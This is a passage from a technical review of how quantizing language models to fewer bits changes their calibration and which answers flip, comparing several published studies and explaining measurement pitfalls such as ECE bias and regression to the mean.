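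This bias does not cancel when the tester subtracts one model's ECE from the other's. Roelofs and colleagues found that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models. On 1,000 new questions, the copy's ECE would average about 0.051, close to its true value, so the measured increase would be around 0.035 instead of 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues recommend a debiased version of ECE, which estimates the chance error in each bin and subtracts it. This version worked best for well-calibrated models.

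The tester also needs to know how much the difference between the two models could vary by chance. A paired bootstrap estimates this by drawing 1,000 questions from the test set with replacement and recomputing the difference from both models' results on them. This is repeated a thousand or more times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Because both models answered the same questions, variation in question difficulty largely cancels out. The bootstrap does not remove ECE's bias, because each resample is biased too.

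In the worked example, the Brier score rises by 0.0053. If the tester pairs each question's results from before and after quantization, the standard error of that increase is about 0.0023, which gives an interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.010. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would raise the standard error to about 0.009, and the increase would be indistinguishable from chance. Even with pairing, the interval would include zero if the test had only 299 questions, the number that Yang and colleagues used from the ARC-Challenge science test. A small test that finds no significant change is therefore weak evidence that quantization preserved calibration, especially for the low-confidence group, which has the fewest answers and accounts for most of the loss of calibration here.

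### When accuracy changes too

In the example, accuracy stayed the same, but an overconfident model's ECE also rises if accuracy falls while confidence hardly moves, as happened to Qwen3-0.6B after plain rounding to 4 bits. The damage is real for the operator, but a study should attribute it to lost accuracy rather than to a shift in confidence. High accuracy can also hide poor confidence estimates. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that is nearly always right can get a deceptively low ECE by being uniformly confident.

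Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, propose three ways to separate the two effects:

- Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In their tests this kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- Keep all the questions, but reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the original scores 79% and the copy 75%, each right answer from the original gets a weight of 0.75/0.79 = 0.95 and each wrong one 0.25/0.21 = 1.19.
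- Have both models rate the same pool of answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these methods reversed the ECE ranking. Quantized models usually differ less in accuracy from their originals than these pairs do from each other, so reversals are probably rarer. The paper recommends reweighting as the default. Reweighting also suits quantization better, because the first method discards every question that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, including some of the questions that quantization affected most.

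Zhong and colleagues used a version of the third method for their published figures. They collected up to seven different answers to each question from each model and had every model rate all of them. This holds accuracy constant, but a deployed model rates only the answer it is about to give, and the pool includes answers it would never give.

How large a change looks also depends on whether a study reports it in relative or absolute terms. Zhong and colleagues report relative changes, (quantized − original) / original × 100, while Proskurina and colleagues report changes in points. On HellaSwag, Proskurina and colleagues found that LLaMA's calibration error rose by 4.07 points from 37.8, a relative increase of 11%. The same rise from 2 points would be an increase of more than 200%, and from the worked example's ECE of 0 the relative change is undefined. Relative changes in the Brier score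 tend to look small because the score is well above zero even for a calibrated model. In the worked example, the quantized copy's score is only 4% (0.0053) higher than the original's, although the original had no miscalibration. A comparison should therefore give both models' scores and accuracies, with an interval for each difference, so that readers can calculate the relative change and see whether lost accuracy explains it.

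## What published comparisons found about calibration

Five studies compared the calibration of language models and their quantized copies on the same questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that quantized models are consistently worse calibrated than their originals, while Singh and Sajjad call the effect generally minor. The studies differ in most of the choices described in the previous sections.

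| Study | Models | Quantizer | Questions | Confidence and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | 13 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights (BLOOM, OPT, Mistral, LLaMA) | 4-bit GPTQ | Six tests of commonsense, science and reading | Whole-answer probability; ECE or adaptive calibration error |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit GPTQ and bitsandbytes | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA | Yes/no probability and stated confidence; Brier score and UBCE |
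| Singh and Sajjad | Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | bitsandbytes at 4 and 8 bits | BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag, toxic comments, movie reviews | Probability of a one-token answer; adaptive calibration error |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral) | 4-bit GPTQ and NF4 | Nine question sets | Option probability, normalized for length; ECE, NLL and Brier score |
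| Khan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B | Simulated plain rounding at 3, 4, 6 and 8 bits | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag | Option-letter probability; ECE |

### More overconfidence after 4-bit GPTQ

The earliest of the five, by Proskurina and colleagues, used six tests. HellaSwag and the science tests ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA have four options per question, and the other three have two. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, PIQA involves choosing the better way to do an everyday task, and XStoryCloze involves choosing the right ending to a short story.

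Quantization was generally found to increase a calibration error that was already high. On ARC-Easy, for example, the error rose by 0.8 points from 7.9 for Mistral, and by 2.2 points from 25.1 for BLOOM-1.1B. Mistral's error on OpenBookQA rose by 2.1 points from 45.2. But the error fell on BoolQ by 2.9 points for BLOOM-560M and 3.5 points for OPT-125M, and on PIQA by about half a point for LLaMA and Mistral.

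These decreases probably don't show better calibration. The original Mistral got 83.6% of BoolQ questions right with an average confidence of 76.2%, yet its reported calibration error is 38.6. Subtracting the reported error from average confidence gives 37 to 38 for all 13 models, although their accuracy ranges from 55% to 84%. On PIQA the same subtraction always gives 49 to 51. The reported errors therefore seem to measure the gap between confidence and a fixed number, perhaps the share of questions for which one of the two labels is correct, instead of the gap between confidence and accuracy. BLOOM-560M's error and average confidence on BoolQ both fell by exactly 2.85 points. On XStoryCloze, the error and the average confidence add up to about 100 for every model, so those errors don't depend on accuracy either.

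On the four-option tests, the reported errors do follow confidence minus accuracy, and the results are more consistent. The growth in overconfidence already seen in four models on HellaSwag appears in all 13. Confidence in the true answer fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points, while confidence in the chosen answer changed by at most 0.3 points. Overconfidence therefore grew by roughly 0.4 to 2.8 points, most in LLaMA and then in Mistral.

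### Confidence in a fixed set of answers

Every model in the study by Zhong and colleagues rated the same pool of answers, so lost accuracy can't explain their results. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Three models, two quantizers, two question sets, two confidence signals and two measures gave 48 comparisons, and the error was higher after quantization in 41 of them. The table shows the relative change in the Brier score, the more reliable of the two measures.

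| Model | Questions | Yes/no, bitsandbytes | Yes/no, GPTQ | Stated, bitsandbytes | Stated, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | +21.1% | +23.6% | +3.1% | +48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | +17.1% | +7.7% | +1.6% | +24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | +1.7% | −0.7% | +1.6% | −1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | +3.0% | −2.5% | +2.3% | +0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | +4.9% | +24.0% | +0.5% | +3.6% |
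| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | +1.8% | +36.4% | +3.6% | +6.6% |

The score rose in 21 of these 24 comparisons, but the median increase was only 3.4%. All seven increases above 15% came from Llama or from the GPTQ copy of Qwen, and no change for Mistral exceeded 3%. All 48 comparisons come from six quantized models, so the count of 41 of 48 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how large the errors were. An increase could reflect poorer separation of right answers from wrong ones as well as worse calibration.

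It is also unclear what some of the comparisons measured. Zhong and colleagues downloaded ready-made quantized models, and they list an instruction-tuned Qwen original alongside a bitsandbytes copy whose name lacks "Instruct". If the list is accurate, the bitsandbytes results for Qwen mix the effect of quantization with that of instruction tuning. The GPTQ copies came from three different publishers, who may have quantized them using different samples.

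Zhong and colleagues also measured stated confidence on ARC in six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They conclude that quantization harms calibration at every size, but UBCE fell in 4 of the 12 comparisons, including both at 0.5 billion weights. At 32 billion it changed by less than 2%. At 7 billion it rose by about a quarter with both quantizers, but in their main results, the changes were −1.6% and +0.2% for what appears to be the same comparison. This test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

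### Mixed results with other models and measures

Singh and Sajjad tested more questions than the other studies, from 1,838 on PIQA to about 10,000 on BoolQ, and found that quantization did not shift calibration error in a consistent direction. At 4 bits, the error rose on some tasks and fell on others for Llama-2-7B, and stayed similar or fell for Phi-2. Mistral's error tended to fall. Both Qwen models had the same or higher error at lower precision. They show these errors only in a chart, without confidence intervals, so it is hard to check how small the changes were or how many were due to chance.

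Quantization usually reduced accuracy by 1–4%, but the 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% on a test that asks whether a comment is toxic. Its average confidence on that test fell by 13%. When accuracy and confidence fall by similar amounts, the gap between them hardly changes, so calibration error can look stable. Even so, a moderation service that sends comments to a person when the model's confidence is below 0.70 would probably have to send many more.

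Singh and Sajjad also cite Proskurina and colleagues as showing that GPTQ improves calibration. Proskurina and colleagues concluded the opposite, so the citation shouldn't count as support for the milder view.

Yang and colleagues published the broadest comparison in August 2026. They tested each quantizer in 72 settings, pairing eight models with nine question sets. The table shows the share of settings in which the quantized copy did worse than the original.

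| 4-bit quantizer and sample | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4, no sample | 85% | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | 76% | 58% | 64% | 83% |
| GPTQ, C4 web text | 83% | 65% | 68% | 78% |
| GPTQ, random questions and answers | 83% | 61% | 76% | 86% |

The ECE results are close to an even split. With Wikipedia text, ECE rose in 42 of 72 settings, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about one time in ten. With NF4, ECE rose in 48 of 72, which would be much less likely by chance, but the same eight models recur throughout, so the settings are less informative than 72 independent tests. Each question set also had only 299 to 1,000 questions, so sampling error could easily reverse the sign of a small change.

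ECE changed little in the averages that Yang and colleagues report for NF4 and two of the GPTQ versions in the table. The change ranged from −0.9 to +1.2 points across ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions) and a set of questions about whether a passage contains the answer to a given question. On the other six sets, it ranged from +0.2 to +1.5 points. Individual models can change by more than these averages.

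Accuracy fell more consistently than ECE rose. Average accuracy on those six sets dropped from 72.3% to 69.5% with NF4 and to 68.8% with GPTQ and random questions. These losses are about three times the 1% that *Accuracy is Not All You Need* gives as the usual limit. Small model size may explain part of the difference, since five of the eight models had 3 billion weights or fewer. An operator relying on the common finding that quantization preserves accuracy still has to check it for their model and task.

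### What changes with the number of bits

Only Khan and colleagues (November 2026) compared several bit-widths with the same rounding method. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, some from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They showed each question with its options in eight different orders. All results are percentages.

| Bits | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B confidence | 0.6B ECE | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B confidence | 1.7B ECE |
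|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 18.2 | 67.4 | 91.4 | 24.0 |
| 8 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 18.3 | 67.0 | 91.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 51.2 | 67.9 | 16.7 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 33.2 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 28.4 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 26.6 | 61.7 | 35.1 |

Rounding to 8 or 6 bits changed expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 1.5 points. At 4 bits, ECE rose by 15.0 points in the smaller model and 4.4 in the larger one, mostly because accuracy fell while confidence stayed nearly the same. At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, yet the smaller model was more confident than it had been before rounding.

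The 15-point rise may not be typical of 4-bit models, because Khan and colleagues used plain rounding, which usually loses more accuracy at this precision than GPTQ or AWQ, and both models are very small. They also simulated quantization by rounding the weights and computing at 16 bits, so the results don't include any differences that low-precision software might add.

As with accuracy, the size of the weight error did not determine its effect on calibration. Random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding error gave an ECE of 22.4% in the smaller model, compared with 33.2% for rounding, and 31.9% in the larger model, compared with 28.4% for rounding. Each noise figure comes from a single random draw.

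In Singh and Sajjad's tests, quantizing to 8 bits sometimes changed a model's behavior. The 8-bit Llama-2-7B was consistently better calibrated than the original, but the 8-bit Phi-2 had erratic calibration and lost 17% of its accuracy on movie reviews, a larger drop than at 4 bits. One possible reason is that the 8-bit method in bitsandbytes also rounds most activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers, while the 4-bit method rounds only the weights. An 8-bit copy is therefore not necessarily safer than a 4-bit one.

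### Evidence from vision-language and fine-tuned models

Quantization can improve calibration, and the largest set of examples comes from models that don't generate text. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten CLIP-type models, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Of 20,160 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, nearly 40% had lower ECE than the original model, and 8.5% improved in both ECE and accuracy.

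The effect of quantization on calibration depended on the training data and the quantization method. Models trained on curated image collections often became better calibrated, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a noisier collection from the web. Quantizing after training raised ECE the most, by 98%, when it included the text encoder. Methods that continued training with the rounding applied lowered ECE by 5% overall. These averages cover only the quantizations that Bouguerra and colleagues class as successful, so they may understate how much a poor quantization harms calibration.

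Their explanation for the improvements is not fully convincing. They suggest that quantization noise reduces the overconfidence typical of such models, but they also find that the models trained on curated data were underconfident before quantization. Lowering those models' confidence would worsen their calibration, so something else must have improved it.

The 40% figure does not estimate how often a language model will improve. CLIP-type models use a single learned scale to turn image–text similarity into probabilities, and Bouguerra and colleagues argue that quantization makes this scale out of date. Their results include both large improvements and large losses, so a study's findings can depend on which models it includes.

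Sharma compared two quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One was an instruction-tuned model quantized after training, and the other was made by using QLoRA to fine-tune weights that were already quantized. ECE was 0.293 for the first and 0.038 for the QLoRA version, which was less accurate. Because both versions use quantized weights, the gap doesn't show how either differs from an unquantized model. Sharma also notes that the two had different amounts of instruction tuning, which could account for part of the gap.

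### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether confidence falls along with accuracy. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, both before and after quantization,

change in ECE = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

The table applies this to four comparisons. For the two from Yang and colleagues, the changes in confidence are estimates based on average accuracy and average confidence on right and wrong answers across six question sets. All changes are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction.

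| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit plain rounding (Khan and colleagues) | −5.6 | −1.2 | +4.4 |
| LLaMA on HellaSwag, GPTQ (Proskurina and colleagues) | −3.2 | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| Eight models, NF4 (Yang and colleagues) | −2.9 | −0.8 | +2.1 |
| Eight models, GPTQ with random questions (Yang and colleagues) | −3.5 | −3.7 | −0.3 |

The last two rows show why ECE alone is a poor basis for choosing between quantized models. The GPTQ copies were slightly less accurate than the NF4 copies but no more overconfident than the originals. Their confidence fell by almost four points, so fewer of their answers would probably pass a fixed confidence threshold. The NF4 copies kept most of their confidence, so about as many of their answers would probably pass as before, with more errors among them.

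How far confidence can fall depends partly on how a study computes it. Proskurina and colleagues multiply token probabilities, and on HellaSwag the resulting confidence stays near its ceiling even for wrong answers, so almost every loss of accuracy increases calibration error. Yang and colleagues average over tokens instead. Their original models had an average confidence of about 80% on the six sets, which had more room to fall as accuracy fell. This probably explains part of why Proskurina and colleagues found that overconfidence rose in all 13 models on HellaSwag, while Yang and colleagues found a nearly even split between increases and decreases in ECE across 72 settings.

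Zhong and colleagues found that no confidence signal was consistently more robust to quantization than the others. On ARC-Challenge, stated confidence was more robust than the yes/no probability when Llama was quantized with bitsandbytes, but less robust when it was quantized with GPTQ.

The quantizers don't have a consistent ranking either. GPTQ raised the Brier score more than bitsandbytes did in all four comparisons for Qwen and three of four for Llama, but in none for Mistral. In Yang and colleagues' tests, NF4 raised ECE in more settings than any of the GPTQ versions in the table, and GPTQ's result changed with the quantization sample.

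Model family is an unreliable guide to how quantization affects calibration. Mistral changed least in tests by Zhong and colleagues and tended to improve in those by Singh and Sajjad, but in tests by Proskurina and colleagues its overconfidence on HellaSwag grew by about 1.4 points, more than that of any BLOOM or OPT model. A family name can also cover quite different models. The "Llama" results come from the original LLaMA, Llama 2 and several versions of Llama 3, and there is little reason to expect these to react to rounding in the same way.

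The studies also disagree partly because they used different measures. Yang and colleagues found harm more often with the Brier score than with ECE on the same model outputs. Zhong and colleagues used the Brier score and UBCE, so they would probably find harm more often than a study that used ECE, even with the same models.

### What the results support

The evidence suggests that a 4-bit GPTQ or NF4 copy of a model with up to about 8 billion weights will probably be somewhat more overconfident than the original, usually by a few percentage points or less. Some copies show larger increases, and others become better calibrated. The published results aren't enough to predict whether a particular copy's calibration will improve or worsen. Changes are usually smaller at 6 or 8 bits, but the 8-bit Phi-2 result is a good reason to test those copies too.

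The only results for models above 13 billion weights are the UBCE figures that Zhong and colleagues give for two Qwen models. Proskurina and colleagues found that, except in LLaMA, larger models' probabilities for the correct answer stayed closer to the originals. This gives some reason to expect smaller changes in models above 13 billion weights, but they did not test whether the pattern continues beyond that size. All five studies used short answers or fixed options, so they provide little evidence about confidence in long explanations or code.

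Expected calibration error (ECE) can stay the same after quantization even if accuracy and average confidence both fall, so an unchanged ECE doesn't rule out a problem. Averages can also hide shifts in confidence on individual questions. Proskurina and colleagues found that these shifts were largest where the original model was least confident.

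## Finding which questions change most

To find the questions on which confidence changed, a tester can group them by the original model's confidence and measure the change in each group:

1. Run both models on the same questions with the same prompt, and save the logit and probability of every option.
2. Divide the questions into groups by the original's chosen-answer confidence, for example 0.50 to 0.60, 0.60 to 0.70 and so on.
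3. For each question, take the copy's confidence in the answer that the original chose, and subtract the original's confidence in it.
4. For each group, report the number of questions, the average change, the average size of the change regardless of direction, and the agreement, which is the share of questions on which both models pick the same answer.

The average absolute change counts rises and falls that cancel out in the average signed change. The tester should also record the copy's confidence in its own choice. Suppose the original model gives option A 0.52 and option B 0.48, and the quantized copy gives A 0.42 and B 0.58. Confidence in the original's answer has fallen by 0.10, but confidence in the chosen answer has risen by 0.06 because the copy picks B.

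Proskurina and colleagues grouped HellaSwag questions by the original model's confidence, then compared BLOOM and OPT models before and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. Confidence changed most in the low-confidence groups and much less where the original model was confident. Uncertain questions were rare in this test. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model's confidence in its chosen answers averaged 96.3%, so it can have been below 70% on at most one question in eight. Large changes on so few questions can leave the overall average almost unchanged, and BLOOM's moved by only 0.04 percentage points.

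### How much softmax explains

Low-confidence answers would move more even if quantization disturbed the logits equally on every question. With two options, the probability of the top one depends only on the margin m, the difference between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A small change in the margin m changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so the same small change in m moves p about five times as far at 0.50 as at 0.95. The table shows the effect of quantization raising or lowering the margin by 0.4, for example by shifting each logit by 0.2 in opposite directions. The last column averages the two outcomes.

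| Original confidence | Margin | Margin + 0.4 | Margin − 0.4 | Average chosen-answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60, other option | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55, other option | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Softmax alone would therefore produce the pattern that Proskurina and colleagues found. An operator can use their result to predict where confidence will move, but it doesn't show that quantization does more damage to how the model handles uncertain questions.

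A tester can separate the two explanations by repeating the comparison in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the softmax. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 changes the log-odds by 0.4, and so does moving from 0.95 to 0.966. If the groups move by similar amounts on this scale, softmax accounts for the pattern. If the low-confidence groups still move more, quantization disturbs their logits more. Probabilities very close to 1 lose precision when software rounds them, so the tester should calculate log-odds from the saved logits.

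The same formula covers questions with more than two options if m is the log-odds of one option against all the others combined. The probability then changes most when it is near 0.50, even though the lowest possible confidence is below that. In a four-way tie, adding 0.4 to one option's log-odds raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.33, slightly less than the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 that the same addition produces.

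### Extra confidence without extra accuracy

When the model is evenly split between two options, a disturbance in either direction raises its confidence in the chosen answer to 0.60, because the model picks whichever option gained probability. If the errors are unrelated to which option is correct, the model is still right half the time. It was perfectly calibrated on these questions before quantization and is overconfident by ten points afterwards, even though the disturbances average to zero.

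The same thing happens at 0.55, with some loss of accuracy. Half of the questions keep their answer, with confidence of 0.65, and the other half switch to the second option, with confidence of 0.55. If the original was calibrated, the unchanged answers are right 55% of the time and the new ones 45%. Average confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.60 while accuracy falls from 55% to 50%. From 0.60 upward, a disturbance of this size changes no answers, so accuracy stays the same and average confidence falls by less than one percentage point.

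Real errors vary in size, but assuming that they average to zero is a reasonable starting point, since Felicio found that compression narrowed close gaps about as often as it widened them. A rise in confidence in the lowest group doesn't show that quantization makes the model more confident in general, because random errors would also raise confidence there.

### A false pattern from the grouping itself

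Grouping by the original's scores can also create a pattern of its own. Suppose two models give four questions these chosen-answer confidences:

| Question | Original | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Both columns hold the same four values, so the copy is as confident overall as the original. The pattern of changes across questions depends on which model's confidence is used to group them. Confidence rose by 0.10 on the question where the original was least certain and fell by 0.10 where it was most certain, which suggests that quantization pulled confidence toward the middle. Grouping by the copy's confidence suggests that quantization pushed confidence away from the middle, because the copy's lowest value, on question 2, was higher in the original, and its highest value, on question 3, was lower.

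Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It appears when two sets of scores have a similar spread but don't match perfectly, and an analyst selects the extremes of one set. Quantized models can easily meet these conditions. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that the overall distribution of uncertainty stayed much the same after quantization while individual responses changed. If the distribution stays exactly the same but questions move within it, average confidence in the lowest group can rise but not fall.

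Regression to the mean may have contributed to the HellaSwag result too. Average confidence was around 0.96, so an answer at 0.50 had much further to regress than an answer at 0.99.

The quickest check is to repeat the analysis with groups based on the copy's confidence. If the direction of the changes reverses, as it does in the example, at least part of the pattern comes from the grouping. Another option is to group by the average of the two models' confidences. In the example, this pairs question 1 with question 2 and question 3 with question 4, and the average change in each pair is zero. This method can mislead when one model's confidences are more spread out than the other's.

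A stronger check uses one set of runs to form the groups and another to measure the change. Khan and colleagues used eight option orders for each question, which would allow this. A tester can group questions by the original model's confidence under one order, then compare the original and the quantized copy under another. The tester can also compare the original with itself under two orders. Quantization plays no part in any change found there, so that change gives a baseline for judging the copy.

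### When the answer changes

Yang and colleagues give the exact condition for the top two options to change places. If m is the original margin, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors that quantization adds to the logits of the top option and the runner-up, they swap when

e₂ − e₁ > m

Only the difference between the two logits' errors can change their order, so an error that raises both equally has no effect on it. If the original logits are 2.0 and 1.0, errors of −0.4 and +0.4 shrink the margin from 1.0 to 0.2 but preserve the answer, while errors of −0.6 and +0.6 change it. With three or more options, a third option can overtake both, so the tester has to make this comparison between the top answer and every other option.

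The condition also limits how many answers can change. If no logit moves by more than 0.2, an answer can change only if its original margin is at most 0.4. With two options, that means a confidence of about 0.60 or less. The share of questions with margins this small is an upper limit on the share of changed answers. The actual share is usually lower, because many errors are smaller than the maximum and many widen the margin.

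Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.95 and 0.05. The margin grows from ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, a change of about 2.9. An equally large change in the other direction would give the second option about 0.95, so errors of this size would reverse many close answers and some quite confident ones. Their measurements suggest that typical shifts are much smaller. The gap between the top two probabilities grows by 0.88 in the example, but the average drift across their nine question sets was 0.14 with NF4 and 0.19 with GPTQ and Wikipedia text.

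### Confident answers are not always safe

A wide margin in the original model protects an answer only if the errors from quantization are small compared with that margin. Khan and colleagues tested this indirectly by counting how often a model changed its answer when they reordered the options. The table shows the share of pairs of orderings that gave different answers, for the questions with the smallest and largest margins in the original model.

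| Model | Smallest margins | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, original | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 70% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 59% | 17% |

Khan and colleagues point out that the pattern in the original models is partly true by definition, because a small margin means that a small shift changes the answer. The quantized copies are more informative. After plain rounding to 4 bits, even the answers that the smaller model had given with the widest margins changed in half of the pairs.

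A likely reason is that the errors in this copy did not average to zero. The copy chose option A 78% of the time, regardless of what the option said. A consistent bias toward one letter can overcome a wide margin that small random errors can't, and the softmax calculation above does not account for this bias. A tester can look for it by comparing how often each model chooses each letter.

The fragile questions also differed between copies. Khan and colleagues ranked questions by how often reordering changed the answer, then compared the rankings from the original and quantized models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the original and the 8-bit copy scored 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.97 for the larger. At 4 bits, the scores fell to 0.20 and 0.64. Two copies of the smaller model with random noise of equal strength scored only 0.15 against each other.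 For these models, a list of fragile questions from the original is therefore a good guide to an 8-bit copy but can be a poor guide to a 4-bit copy. Larger models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ will probably keep more of the original ranking.

### Fifty quantized models tested for social bias

The broadest evidence on which answers change comes from Hua and colleagues. They tested five quantized copies, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits, of each of ten instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Nine of their 13 datasets have fixed answer options. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and, on their scale, 1 when every option has an equal share. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

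The table shows how often the chosen option changed in five of the datasets. High uncertainty means entropy above 0.66, and low means 0.33 or less.

| Dataset | Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Questions whose context leaves the answer open | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices | Polarizing questions answered in a role | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet | Choosing how a text continues | 11% | 2% | 1% |
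| Credit | Predicting whether a person will repay a loan | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw | Judging whether a comment is toxic | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The ratios for BBQ and StereoSet are about 3.5 and 11, matching the two ends of the reported range. Only 1% of the StereoSet responses had low uncertainty, so the upper ratio would shift noticeably if a tenth of a percent more or fewer answers in that group had changed. In the other three datasets, the rate for confident responses rounds to zero, which makes the direction of the result clear but leaves the ratio uncertain.

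These uncertainty groups are wide. With two options, an entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.83, so answers with confidence of 0.55 and 0.80 both count as highly uncertain. Hua and colleagues also average each option's probability over its tokens, which tends to bring the options closer together. In the Credit data, 62% of responses fell into the high-uncertainty group. Narrower groups would show more precisely where answers start to change.

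Entropy can also fail to identify questions where two answers are nearly tied. The BBQ questions have three options, and the models gave almost no probability to "unknown". An even split between the other two has an entropy of 0.63, just below the limit for high uncertainty, even though the margin is zero and a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the answer. This probably explains why 12% of the medium group changed on BBQ, compared with at most 6% in the medium groups of the other datasets. The margin is a better grouping variable than entropy for predicting which answers change.

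Hua and colleagues tested whether quantization changed each dataset's overall bias scores by more than chance would explain. On average, 2% of the scores changed significantly with 8-bit quantization, compared with 9% to 13% with the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Besides confidence, it is useful to group questions by the subject or group of people they concern. After plain rounding to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B switched between a biased and an unbiased response on 39% of the BBQ questions about men, and biased responses rose by 18.6 percentage points. Averaged over all 50 copies, the rise for the same questions was only 1.6 points. An operator whose users ask about particular subjects or groups of people should check each of them separately. Results for small groups of questions need caution. The largest drop in biased responses on BBQ, 28.6 points for questions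 about pansexual people, comes from 32 questions and one of 50 models.

### Raising and lowering uncertainty by training

Uncertainty and changed answers could be associated because some questions are harder for a model in every respect. Hua and colleagues therefore changed the uncertainty of Qwen2.5-0.5B before quantizing it. They used 5,322 BBQ questions, half for training and half for testing. They trained one version of the model to prefer the "unknown" answer to the stereotyped one, which made it more certain. They trained the other to divide probability more evenly between those two answers. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Answers changed more often where training had raised uncertainty and less often where training had lowered it.

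The flip condition predicts this result. When training widens the margin, it takes a larger error to reverse the answer, even if quantization disturbs the logits exactly as much as before. But Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have altered the weights in other ways that affect rounding, and they tested only one very small model with one quantizer. An earlier abstract of the study, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, describes the experiment as causal evidence, while the later version leaves establishing a full causal link to future work.

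### Why many changed answers cost little accuracy

Answers that change easily are often wrong to begin with. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) showed this in image classifiers by reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4 while keeping the activations at 8 bits. Low-confidence predictions changed first, and the error rate rose by far less than the share of predictions that changed. The error rate climbed faster once the rounding was coarse enough to change confident predictions too.

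Xia and colleagues argue that overconfidence protects accuracy under quantization. Suppose quantization changes a classifier's labels on 100 images where it had 60% confidence, and 30 of the new labels are right. If the classifier was calibrated, 60 of the old labels were right, so the number of correct labels falls by 30. If it was overconfident, fewer of the old labels were right. With 45 right, the number falls by only 15.

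The evidence for this argument is limited. ResNet56, the more overconfident of the two main networks, lost less accuracy for each changed prediction than ResNet50. But the networks had different designs and classified different sets of images, and Xia and colleagues say that a direct comparison is difficult. MobileNetV2 was about as well calibrated as ResNet50 but lost far more accuracy, so calibration is not the only influence. *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (2023) reports a tendency for better-calibrated models to perform worse after quantization, but four networks are too few to establish one.

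The first part of the result matters more for language models, and it is a reason to report agreement for each confidence group alongside accuracy.

### Uncertain tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and quantization can change that working at any token. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, gave an original model and its 3-bit AWQ copy the same text up to each point and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two models differed most where the original was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original's entropy and the divergence of the two models.

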